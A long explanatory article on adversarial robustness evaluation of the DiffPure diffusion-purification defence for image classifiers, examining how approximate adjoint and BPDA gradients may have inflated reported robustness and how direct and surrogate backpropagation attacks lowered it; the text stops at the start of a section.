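# Was the robustness of diffusion purification overestimated because attackers had poor gradients?

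## How diffusion purification works and why it is hard to attack

Diffusion purification defends image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed very slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. The defence adds random noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network that turns noisy images into realistic clean ones), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Ideally, removing the noise also removes the attacker's changes.

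The best-known version is DiffPure, which a team at NVIDIA and Caltech described in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). They reported that it withstood strong attacks better than the leading alternative, adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier itself on adversarial examples. Other researchers have since attacked DiffPure by different means and measured much less robustness, but they do not all agree on why. Much of the argument concerns gradients, the derivatives an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Getting good gradients through DiffPure takes a lot of computation, and the 2022 attacks used approximate ones. But measured robustness can also fall because the attack algorithm improves, or because evaluators count the defence's successes more strictly or allow the attacker larger changes.

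### What the attacker may do

If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example when it lies within a set distance of x and the classifier gives it a different label. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) states this definition for any measure of distance, and studies differ in the measure and limit they choose.

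Most studies limit the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Image files typically store brightness in each colour channel as a number from 0 to 255, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 can change every value by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some studies instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the overall Euclidean size of the change, often to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A score under one limit can't be converted into a score under the other.

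These limits are a convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the limits match real-world threats poorly, since a real attacker has no particular reason to restrict how much each pixel changes. They defend the convention because it makes claims precise enough to refute, and because a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

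An evaluation must also specify what the attacker knows. The standard assumption is white-box access, which means the attacker has the classifier, the diffusion model, all their parameters and the full procedure. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. For a randomised defence like DiffPure, the noise is the closest equivalent to a key. The defender may keep each fresh draw secret, provided the attacker knows its distribution.

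Finally, the attack should be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it for this particular defence after seeing how the defence works. An attack that ignores the purifier yields almost no information about it. For example, Nie and colleagues ran a standard attack on their CIFAR-10 classifier alone and drove its accuracy to zero, but DiffPure classified 89.58% of the same attacked images correctly, about as well as it does on unaltered images.

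### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and goes on labelling correctly under every change within the limit. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because there are far too many possible changes to check. As Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, explain, evaluators instead run a particular attack and count the images that survive it. If an attack breaks 300 images out of 1,000, the reported robust accuracy is at most 70%. A better attack may break 200 more, but no attack can restore the images that another has already broken. So every reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, and stronger attacks tighten it. (With a randomised defence the same image may fail on one run and pass on the next, so the figure also depends on how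 many runs the evaluator counts, which became a dispute of its own.)

Robust accuracy is also an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test. It starts at the original image, or at a random point near it, and repeats one update:

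xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) ]

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so each step moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount η, in the direction that should raise the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the limit back within it. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single large step of this kind.

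Against an undefended classifier, PGD works almost at once. Doldo and colleagues attacked a standard ImageNet network at the 4/255 limit and needed a median of three steps. Defended networks misclassify some images only after thousands of steps, and the usual recommendation is to run at least 1,000. PGD with a fixed step size may also stall, moving indefinitely between the same few points on the edge of the allowed region.

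Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such failures less likely. It runs four attacks with preset parameters and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve the step size when progress slows, and restart from the best point so far. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the classifier's raw scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

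AutoAttack's version for randomised defences averages 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. That caveat proved important for diffusion purification because AutoAttack was built and tuned before DiffPure existed.

### Purification step by step

DiffPure begins by adding noise. A diffusion model is defined over a time scale from 0, a clean image, to 1, almost pure noise, and DiffPure goes only part of the way, to a time t*. It does not need to add the noise bit by bit, because there is a formula that jumps straight there:

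x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value, and α(t*) sets the mixture of image and noise. α(t*) equals exp(−∫β(u)du), with the integral running from 0 to t*, where β is the rate at which the process adds noise. This value falls from 1 at t* = 0, where the image is unchanged, towards 0 as t* grows and noise replaces the image.

DiffPure uses t* = 0.1 for its main CIFAR-10 test, which gives an α of about 0.90 under a common noise schedule. The formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker has made to any pixel.

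Next comes the denoising, and for this there is no shortcut formula. The model works back from t* to 0 in small steps of length Δ:

x(t − Δ) = x(t) + ½β(t)[x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)]Δ + √(β(t)Δ) · z

The trained neural network s estimates the score, the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable under the distribution of real images at that noise level. Each step runs the network once, moves the image in that direction, and then adds a little fresh noise z. After the last step, DiffPure passes the image to the classifier.

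The choice of t* is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that as t* increases, the distribution of noised adversarial images gets steadily closer to the distribution of noised clean images, which favours a large t*. But noise destroys the content of the image as well. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the original clean one:

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖attacker's change‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

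where γ is half the total noise rate up to t*, C₁ depends on the number of pixel values, and C₂ depends on the size of the network's output. The bound holds with high probability, and its last two terms grow with t*.

Neither result guarantees robustness. The first concerns whole distributions, which move closer together without becoming equal, so individual adversarial changes may survive. The second gives its tightest bound at t* = 0, where there is no purification. Together they explain why an intermediate t* is sensible, but whether the defence works has to be tested by experiment.

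The compromise appears in experiments. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.03% at t* = 0.075 to 89.02% at t* = 0.1, and that robust accuracy rose with t* and then fell. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, saw the same rise and fall with a different attack, but the peak came later, at around 200 of 1,000 noising steps.

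Diffusion purification is appealing partly because it can use an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier, without training either against a particular attack. Adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, often do badly against kinds of attack they weren't trained on.

### The memory problem

Attacking DiffPure with PGD requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the purifier's input image. Computing it means differentiating through the classifier and then through every denoising step.

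In principle, an attacker can compute the gradient through the whole purification process. Once the random noise is fixed, the noising formula is a linear function of x, and each denoising step is a smooth calculation involving a neural network, so the chain rule gives the gradient as a product of derivatives, one for each step. But each derivative depends on the values inside the network when that step ran, and standard backpropagation stores those values on the way forward to use them on the way back. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, N.

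DiffPure uses a step length of 0.001, so it takes about 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and about 150 on ImageNet, where t* is 0.15. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory. At the same rate, 100 steps would need around 200 GB.

Exact gradients also take a long time to compute. Lee and Kim's attack makes 200 PGD updates and averages 20 gradients for each. With exact gradients through a 100-step purifier, it would need 400,000 forward and 400,000 backward passes through the denoising network for each test image. Because attacks require computation on this scale, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 test images instead of the full set. The standard error for a sample that small is about two percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little.

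Researchers had run into the memory problem before DiffPure. According to Nie and colleagues, earlier purifiers were tested either only with attacks that need no gradients or with approximate gradients.

The best-known approximation is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced for defences whose derivatives are missing or useless. Suppose that a purifier g cleans the image before the classifier f sees it. BPDA runs the real purifier forwards, but on the way back it replaces the purifier's derivative with that of some simpler function. The usual choice is the identity function, on the reasoning that a purifier returns something close to its input:

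∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), with the right-hand side evaluated at the purified image g(x)

The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. The attacker does not need to store any of the purifier's intermediate results. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps, but the errors can average out.

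BPDA became the default attack on purifiers, and it had worked well against earlier defenses. PixelDefend, an early purifier built on a different kind of generative model, had a claimed robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Its developers had dismissed attacks on the whole system as too difficult, partly because differentiating through it took so much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut that accuracy to 9%.

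However, the identity is a questionable substitute for an effective purifier, because two functions can have similar values but quite different derivatives. If a purifier erases certain kinds of small change, its true derivative in those directions is close to zero, whereas the identity's is one. An attacker using BPDA may therefore make changes that the purifier removes before they reach the classifier. This means a high score under BPDA may only reflect a bad approximation, although a low score does prove that the defence is weak.

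### The randomness problem

The second difficulty is that DiffPure is random. It draws new noise at the start and at every denoising step, so the same image produces a different output and a different gradient on each run. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool one run, which the defence will never repeat.

The general answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to fool classifiers in the physical world, where the angle, lighting and camera noise change between photographs. They optimised the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle over many random viewpoints. Out of 100 photographs of the turtle, an ImageNet classifier labelled 82 as a rifle and two as a turtle.

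Against a randomised purifier, the attacker likewise aims to raise the average loss over the defence's noise. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f(g(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y)]

The attacker runs the defence several times on the current image, computes a gradient for each run, and takes a step in the direction of the average gradient. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs per step, after checking that more runs did not lower robust accuracy further. The error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as much computation.

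It matters that the attacker draws new noise at every step. One defence from 2018 randomly resized each image and padded its edges. The paper that introduced it reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small, fixed set of random patterns, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the fixed-set attack had overfitted to those patterns. With fresh patterns at each step, they reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

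EOT and BPDA deal with different problems, and attackers often combine them. EOT's averaging reduces random error in the gradient, but not systematic error, such as the error BPDA introduces when it treats the purifier as the identity function. That error remains even after averaging 1,000 gradients.

### When a bad gradient looks like a good defence

If PGD follows a useless gradient, it finds no adversarial examples in the allowed region, even if some exist. The evaluator then records the same high robust accuracy as if there were none.

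Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that appeared almost perfectly robust. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and still managed 79.67% under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The full AutoAttack bundle reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. PGD failed because the classifier's raw scores were so large that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

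Athalye and colleagues coined the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design has this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. They describe shattered gradients, which are missing or numerically wrong; stochastic gradients, which vary with the defence's randomness; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which arise when a calculation passes through a very long series of network runs. Seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. DiffPure is a clear candidate for obfuscated gradients, since it is random by design and runs its network about 100 times in a row.

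Evaluators should suspect their attack if a one-step attack works better than one with many steps, if an attack without gradients works better than one with them, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. A defence can pass all of these checks and still have misleading gradients.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test. The evaluator modifies the defence so that it definitely has adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence of robustness.

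Even careful researchers have made these mistakes when evaluating their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) circumvents thirteen published defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks of some kind. The paper notes that the underlying ideas might still have merit, but that the evaluations had not established it. Defenders have the harder task because they must show that no attack works, and a single successful attack proves them wrong.

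Athalye and colleagues do not count a defence as more robust just because fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one. By that standard, the 200 GB of memory an attack needs makes DiffPure harder to evaluate but does not make it more robust. Randomness, however, could provide some real protection. A white-box attacker is allowed to know the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw, so some of the difficulty this causes could remain even if every gradient were exact.

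## 2022: DiffPure and gradients from the adjoint method

According to Lee and Kim, most developers of purifiers before DiffPure treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive white-box attack. But BPDA works better against some purifiers than others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression change an image little, so the identity function is a fair substitute for them. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even when there is nothing to remove, and BPDA is much less effective against them.

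Nie and colleagues ran BPDA with EOT to compare DiffPure with earlier purifiers. DiffPure kept 81.40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, while the best earlier purifier kept 70.01%. Lee and Kim later measured 81.45% for DiffPure with the same kind of attack. To compare DiffPure with adversarial training, Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, the standard test for such training, which needs gradients through the whole system. They computed these gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation and stores no intermediate steps. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64%, almost 11 points lower than under BPDA.

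AutoAttack and the BPDA attack use different step sizes and losses as well as different gradients, so the gradients may not explain the whole drop. Still, the adjoint gradients probably contained information that BPDA's lacked. Nie and colleagues had also tested their defence harder than was usual in the field.

### What Nie and colleagues reported

Nie and colleagues ran both versions of AutoAttack on their 512 test images, because the version for deterministic defences occasionally did more damage than the one for randomised defences, and reported whichever robust accuracy was lower. Their main results, in per cent, were:

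| Dataset and limit | Classifier | DiffPure | Best adversarially trained rival without extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64 | 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29 | 66.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58 | 78.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60 | 80.86 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 40.93 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39 | 39.25 |
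| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 43.18 | 35.50 |

The classifiers are standard image networks of various sizes, and "extra data" means training images from outside the dataset. DiffPure led clearly under the ℓ∞ limits and roughly tied under the ℓ2 limit. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, its 5.4-point lead is about 28 of the 512 images. The sample was slightly easier than the full test set, where the same competing defence scores 63.44%, but both defences were tested on the same images.

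DiffPure's advantage was larger against kinds of attack that the competing classifier was not trained on. For example, Nie and colleagues tested StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness. Under this attack, a classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 55.0%.

DiffPure was slow. Purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, about 190 times as long as classification alone. But if the figures were right, purification with an off-the-shelf diffusion model was more robust than the best specially trained classifiers. All the white-box figures in the table depend on the adjoint gradients.

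### How the adjoint method works

The adjoint method has long been well known for ordinary differential equations, which describe smooth change without randomness. Li, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations*, extended it to stochastic differential equations, which include random noise at every moment. DiffPure's denoising process is defined by a stochastic differential equation, which its code approximates in small steps.

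The method is easiest to derive from a single denoising step:

x(t − Δ) = x(t) + ½β(t)[x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)]Δ + √(β(t)Δ) · z

Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time t. Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier gives the attacker a(0), the gradient at the purified image. The attacker then needs to work back from a(0) to a(t*), the gradient at the noisy image where denoising began.

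The chain rule gives one step of that calculation. Write J(x, t) for the derivative of the score network s with respect to its input image. Then:

a(t) = a(t − Δ) + ½β(t)[a(t − Δ) + 2J(x(t), t)ᵀ a(t − Δ)]Δ

For a CIFAR-10 image, J is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, but the attacker doesn't have to compute all of it because one backward pass through the network gives the product Jᵀa.

The random term z does not appear in the gradient because the denoising step adds it in an amount that does not depend on the image, so its derivative is zero. In the general equation that Li and colleagues consider, the scale of the noise may depend on the current state, and the gradient then has a second term containing the derivative of that scale. DiffPure's noise scale, √β(t), depends only on time, so this second term is zero.

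The noise still affects the gradient indirectly, because it helps determine x(t), the point at which the attacker has to evaluate J. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) also notes that the noise cancels only for unguided purifiers such as DiffPure. Guided purifiers steer their denoising with a calculation that may itself depend on the random draw.

As the step length Δ shrinks towards zero, the update for a becomes a differential equation:

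da = ½β(t)[a + 2J(x, t)ᵀ a] dt

The attacker solves it from t = 0 up to t*, and multiplies the result by √α(t*) to account for the initial noising formula. That gives the gradient with respect to the original input. (Nie and colleagues print this equation with the opposite sign, apparently a misprint. Their experiments used torchsde, a software library from Li and colleagues that constructs the equation automatically.)

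The remaining difficulty is that the equation needs x at every time from 0 to t*, and the denoising run produced those images in the opposite order. Ordinary backpropagation would have stored everything on the way. The adjoint method stores only the final purified image and recovers the others by running the denoising equation in reverse:

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)] dt − √β(t) dW

Here dW stands for the same random increments that the denoising run added, which the reverse run subtracts. The attacker solves the equations for x and a together, as one "augmented" equation. At each step, the computer holds the current x, the current a and the internal values of a single network run, and it discards them once it has computed the next x and a. Memory use is therefore the same for 10,000 steps as for 100.

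Storing the noise to replay it could also have used up memory, since every step has its own draw. Li and colleagues avoid this by regenerating the noise from a single random seed. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the time interval and samples the noise at the midpoint until it reaches the moment it needs. This is slightly slower, since the computation time for L steps grows in proportion to L log L instead of L.

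Reversing a stochastic equation in its usual (Itô) form can reconstruct the wrong path, so Li and colleagues convert it to Stratonovich form first. DiffPure avoids this problem because its noise scale does not depend on the state, which makes the two forms identical.

Nie and colleagues called the adjoint method's gradients "full gradients", in contrast to BPDA's approximate ones. They were full in the sense that the method differentiates through the entire denoising process and replaces no part of it with the identity function. But Kassis and colleagues classify the adjoint method as an approximation, and *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different diffusion purifier, reports that researchers had by then identified the method as a flawed adaptive attack.

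### Where the error comes from

*MALI* (2021), a paper on a more accurate solver, distinguishes the adjoint equation from the numerical method used to solve it. The equation is exact, but errors arise because a computer solves both the denoising equation and its reversal in steps of finite length.

To see how, let F(x, t) stand for the deterministic part of the denoising step, ½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]. Denoising moves from x(t) to x(t − Δ) by adding F(x(t), t)Δ and some noise. The reverse run starts from x(t − Δ) and has to undo that move, but it does not yet know x(t), so it evaluates F at the only image it has. It subtracts F(x(t − Δ), t − Δ)Δ and the same noise, and ends up at a slightly wrong image, x̃(t):

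x̃(t) − x(t) = [F(x(t), t) − F(x(t − Δ), t − Δ)]Δ

The noise cancels, but the two values of F generally do not. The next reverse step starts from x̃(t) instead of x(t), and the errors build up. At t*, the reverse run may be some distance from the image where denoising began. Throughout the run, the attacker evaluates the network's derivative J at images the defence never produced.

Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, analysed this problem for ordinary differential equations two years before DiffPure. One might hope that the errors of the reverse run would undo those of the forward run. They showed that this does not happen. For a solver of order p, each step's error reaches the reconstructed starting point multiplied by a factor whose main part is:

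D + (−1)^(p+1) · D⁻¹

where D is the derivative of the final state with respect to the state at that step. The simplest solver, Euler's method, has order 1, which makes the factor D + D⁻¹. In one dimension D is positive, so the factor is always at least 2.

The D⁻¹ term is a particular problem for purification. A good purifier makes different inputs converge on similar outputs, so D is small in many directions. Running it in reverse makes nearby images diverge and magnifies any error in those directions. The theorem covers deterministic equations, but the same reasoning applies to DiffPure once the noise is fixed. Nie and colleagues used Euler–Maruyama, the stochastic counterpart of Euler's method.

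Zhuang and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by solving the van der Pol equation, a standard nonlinear oscillator, forwards and then backwards from the end point. The two paths did not match. The errors also mattered in practice, as image classifiers trained with gradients based on stored forward states had half the error rate of those trained with the adjoint method.

In *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs*, Kidger, Foster and colleagues (2021) measured the adjoint method's gradient error for stochastic equations. Using a small network, they compared the adjoint gradient with the one obtained by differentiating the solver's actual steps. With standard solvers the error was "very large", though smaller steps reduced it. They designed a solver whose steps can be reversed exactly, which reduced the error to the level of floating-point rounding, and added this solver to torchsde.

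To get exact gradients from this solver, Nie and colleagues would have had to use it for the forward run too, which would have changed how DiffPure itself denoises images.

The error may still have been too small to matter for DiffPure. Li and colleagues proved that the adjoint gradient approaches the true one as the step length goes to zero, and that Euler–Maruyama meets the conditions for this. But they say the rate of convergence is unknown for general solvers, so the accuracy of the gradient with steps of 0.001 has to be checked by experiment.

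### The Gaussian check

Nie and colleagues were aware that their gradients depended on the accuracy of the solver, and they tested them on an example with a known answer. Instead of images, the data are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Adding noise keeps the distribution Gaussian, so no neural network is needed. The exact score is:

s(x, t) = −(x − μₜ)/σₜ², where σₜ² = 1 − (1 − σ₀²)α(t)

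and μₜ is the mean after noising. The exact derivative of the purified number with respect to the noisy one is then:

φ = σ₀²√α(t*) / (1 − α(t*) + σ₀²α(t*))

With DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting of t* = 0.1, α(t*) is about 0.896. If σ₀² = 0.1, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.947 = 0.0947, the denominator is 0.104 + 0.0896 = 0.1936, and φ is about 0.49. Denoising therefore roughly halves any difference between two noisy inputs that receive the same random draws.

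Nie and colleagues computed the same derivative with the adjoint method for five values of σ₀², from 0.01 to 1, and for a range of step lengths. The relative error fell steadily as the steps got shorter. They concluded that adjoint gradients closely match the true ones if the steps are small.

The example can't support that conclusion for a real image purifier, because its score is a linear function of x. The derivative of a linear function is the same everywhere, and here J is simply −1/σₜ². Substituting this into the adjoint equation gives:

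da = ½β(t)[1 − 2/σₜ²] a dt

The state x no longer appears, so the gradient would be exactly the same even if the reverse run reconstructed the wrong values of x. The only remaining error comes from solving this equation for a in finite steps, and it is under 1% for σ₀² = 0.1 and steps of 0.001.

The check therefore could not detect the reconstruction error that Zhuang and colleagues had described, although the example has that error. With σ₀² = 0.01, φ is about 0.08, so running the process in reverse magnifies an error in the final state about twelvefold. This does not affect the adjoint gradient, but only because computing the gradient in this example does not require the state.

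A slightly more realistic example behaves differently. Suppose that the noisy data have two equal peaks, at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.1, and that each peak represents one class. The derivative of the score is now:

J(x) = −10 + 25/cosh²(5x)

The derivative is about +4.9 at x = 0.15 and about −3.0 at x = 0.25. According to the adjoint equation, the gradient grows from one step to the next at the first point and shrinks at the second. A reconstruction error of 0.1 would therefore give the attacker a qualitatively wrong picture of how the purifier responds. The derivative varies most between the two peaks, the region an attacker is trying to reach, where a small change can decide which class the purified number ends up in.

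This example does not show how large the reconstruction errors were in DiffPure. A direct test would have compared adjoint gradients with ordinary backpropagation through the real score network, on a denoising run short enough to fit in memory.

### The other safeguards

In one of several further checks on the real defence, Nie and colleagues reduced the step length from 0.001 to 0.0001 and found that robust accuracy barely changed. This is better evidence than the Gaussian example, because it involves the real network and should be sensitive to reconstruction error. If that error were the main thing weakening the attack, a step ten times shorter should have reduced the error and made the attack noticeably stronger.

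But the check compares the attack only with another version of itself, so a stable score could come from a consistently weak attack as well as from an accurate gradient. If something else, such as AutoAttack's schedule of step sizes, was limiting the attack at both step lengths, robust accuracy would have stayed high. The gradient error could also have been large enough to mislead the attack at both lengths. And because Nie and colleagues used the same step length for purification and for the gradient, changing it altered the defence as well as the attack.

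Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The attack reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.33% accuracy, but DiffPure kept 85.42%, compared with 70.64% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, DiffPure with ResNet-50 kept 62.88% under Square Attack and 40.93% under AutoAttack. They argued that this showed DiffPure's "insensitivity to gradient masking", meaning that its robustness did not come from misleading gradients.

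DiffPure did not show one of the standard warning signs of poor gradients, because the attack without gradients was weaker than the one with them. But this shows only that the adjoint gradients were more useful than random search, which was a weak attack here. Square Attack, which uses random search, lowered DiffPure's accuracy by just 3.6 points from 89.02% on unaltered images, or about 18 images in 512.

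Square Attack can be expected to struggle against DiffPure because it compares losses to decide which changes to keep, and DiffPure's loss varies from run to run even for the same image. The attack may keep a useless change or reject a useful one because of randomness in the purification. Its failure could reflect this noise as much as a real absence of adversarial examples. A gradient-based attack could therefore outperform Square Attack even if its gradients were far from accurate.

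Another experiment attacked only the diffusion model, trying to make the purified image as different as possible from the input. DiffPure kept 85.04% accuracy under this attack, compared with 75.91% when the same PGD variant also targeted the classifier. This suggests that the classifier's loss is a better target, but both attacks used adjoint gradients, so the comparison can't show whether those gradients were accurate.

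The same limitation applies to the number of gradients per step. For the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stopped falling at about five runs, so 20 were probably enough to deal with random variation. But each run's gradient came from a reconstructed path, and more runs would not remove any error they shared.

### Comparing the adjoint method with direct backpropagation

In 2023, Lee and Kim compared adjoint gradients with direct backpropagation. They replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version, the probability flow ODE, and used steps of 0.01. Denoising then takes only ten steps, so direct backpropagation fits in memory. They attacked this purifier on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of gradients, using PGD with EOT at the 8/255 limit. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with direct backpropagation.

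The defence, attack algorithm, perturbation limit and step length were the same in both cases. Only the method of computing the gradient differed, and it accounted for a gap of 34.5 percentage points in robust accuracy. The adjoint method gave a robust accuracy about twice as high as the better gradients did.

They found a smaller gap for SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion. It adds a differential equation to the classifier, designed so that nearby inputs settle at the same point. Under AutoAttack, SODEF kept 57.76% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with direct backpropagation. Without SODEF, the classifier kept 53.69%. SODEF had therefore made the classifier easier to attack, although it appeared to help when tested with adjoint gradients.

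Neither experiment measures the size of the error for DiffPure itself. The deterministic test used steps ten times as long as DiffPure's, which should make reconstruction less accurate. Shorter steps may help, since Nie and colleagues' own adjoint attack had reduced the robust accuracy of a deterministic version of DiffPure to 39.86%. But that attack used AutoAttack instead of PGD, so the two adjoint results are not strictly comparable.

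A conclusive test of the original defence would have required exact gradients through about 100 random denoising steps, but Lee and Kim still did not have enough computer memory to calculate them. They computed gradients through a shorter denoising run instead, and DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%.

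## 2023: Shorter denoising runs give stronger attacks

Some purifiers are small enough for ordinary backpropagation, and attackers had already used it against ADP, which adds noise to an image once and then cleans it in ten steps. ADP's developers reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2021, and their strongest attack used BPDA, which approximates gradients. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) saw no need for an approximation, because ADP consists entirely of differentiable network runs. They backpropagated through all of it, averaged 200 gradients per update to deal with the noise, and cut ADP's robust accuracy to 33.7% in ten updates.

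DiffPure's denoising run was too long to backpropagate through, so Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shorter run that closely approximates it and used them to attack the full defence.

### The surrogate process

Lee and Kim call the shorter purifier a surrogate process. It is possible because a diffusion model can also denoise an image in longer steps than it normally takes. A common formula for one step, from an image xᵢ at noise level i to an image xⱼ at a lower level j, is:

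xⱼ = √αⱼ · x̂ + √(1 − αⱼ − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · z

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in xᵢ, and x̂ is the clean image that would be left if the estimate were right:

x̂ = (xᵢ − √(1 − αᵢ) · ε̂) / √αᵢ

The step mixes this estimated clean image with the amount of noise that belongs at level j. Part of that noise is the network's estimate, and part is a fresh draw, σz. The usual random version is DDPM, and setting σ to zero gives a deterministic version, DDIM.

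Levels i and j don't have to be neighbours, so the same formula can remove the same total noise in 100 steps, in 20, or in one. Longer steps are less accurate because the noise estimate is updated less often.

To attack DiffPure, Lee and Kim lengthened the denoising step from 0.001 to 0.005, which shortens the run from 100 steps to 20. For each PGD update, the attacker backpropagates through the classifier and the 20-step purifier 20 times, averages the gradients, and moves each pixel value by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 updates, the original 100-step defence purifies the final image with newly drawn noise, and the evaluator checks the classifier's label.

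The surrogate gradient is biased because it is the gradient of a slightly different purifier, and averaging over more runs doesn't remove this bias. But the bias can't make DiffPure look weaker than it is, because every image is tested against the full defence. If the surrogate is a poor match, the attack finds fewer adversarial examples and the measured robustness is too high, so it is still a valid upper bound on the true robustness.

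A biased gradient can also be more useful than one from the adjoint method, which relies on inaccurately reconstructed images. The surrogate's derivatives are all computed at images that a working purifier produced, and together they form the exact gradient of that purifier. If two purifiers work in similar ways and turn similar inputs into similar outputs, an attack that works against one will often work against the other.

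The Gaussian example from 2022 roughly shows the size of the bias. With a data variance of 0.1, DiffPure's 100 steps shrink the difference between two noisy inputs to 0.49 of its original size, compared with 0.47 for a 20-step run, 0.45 for 10 steps, and 0.40 for 4 steps. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this error would be harmless if it affected every pixel equally. But in real images the shrinkage depends on the direction of the change, so longer steps also distort the direction of the gradient.

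### How short the run can be

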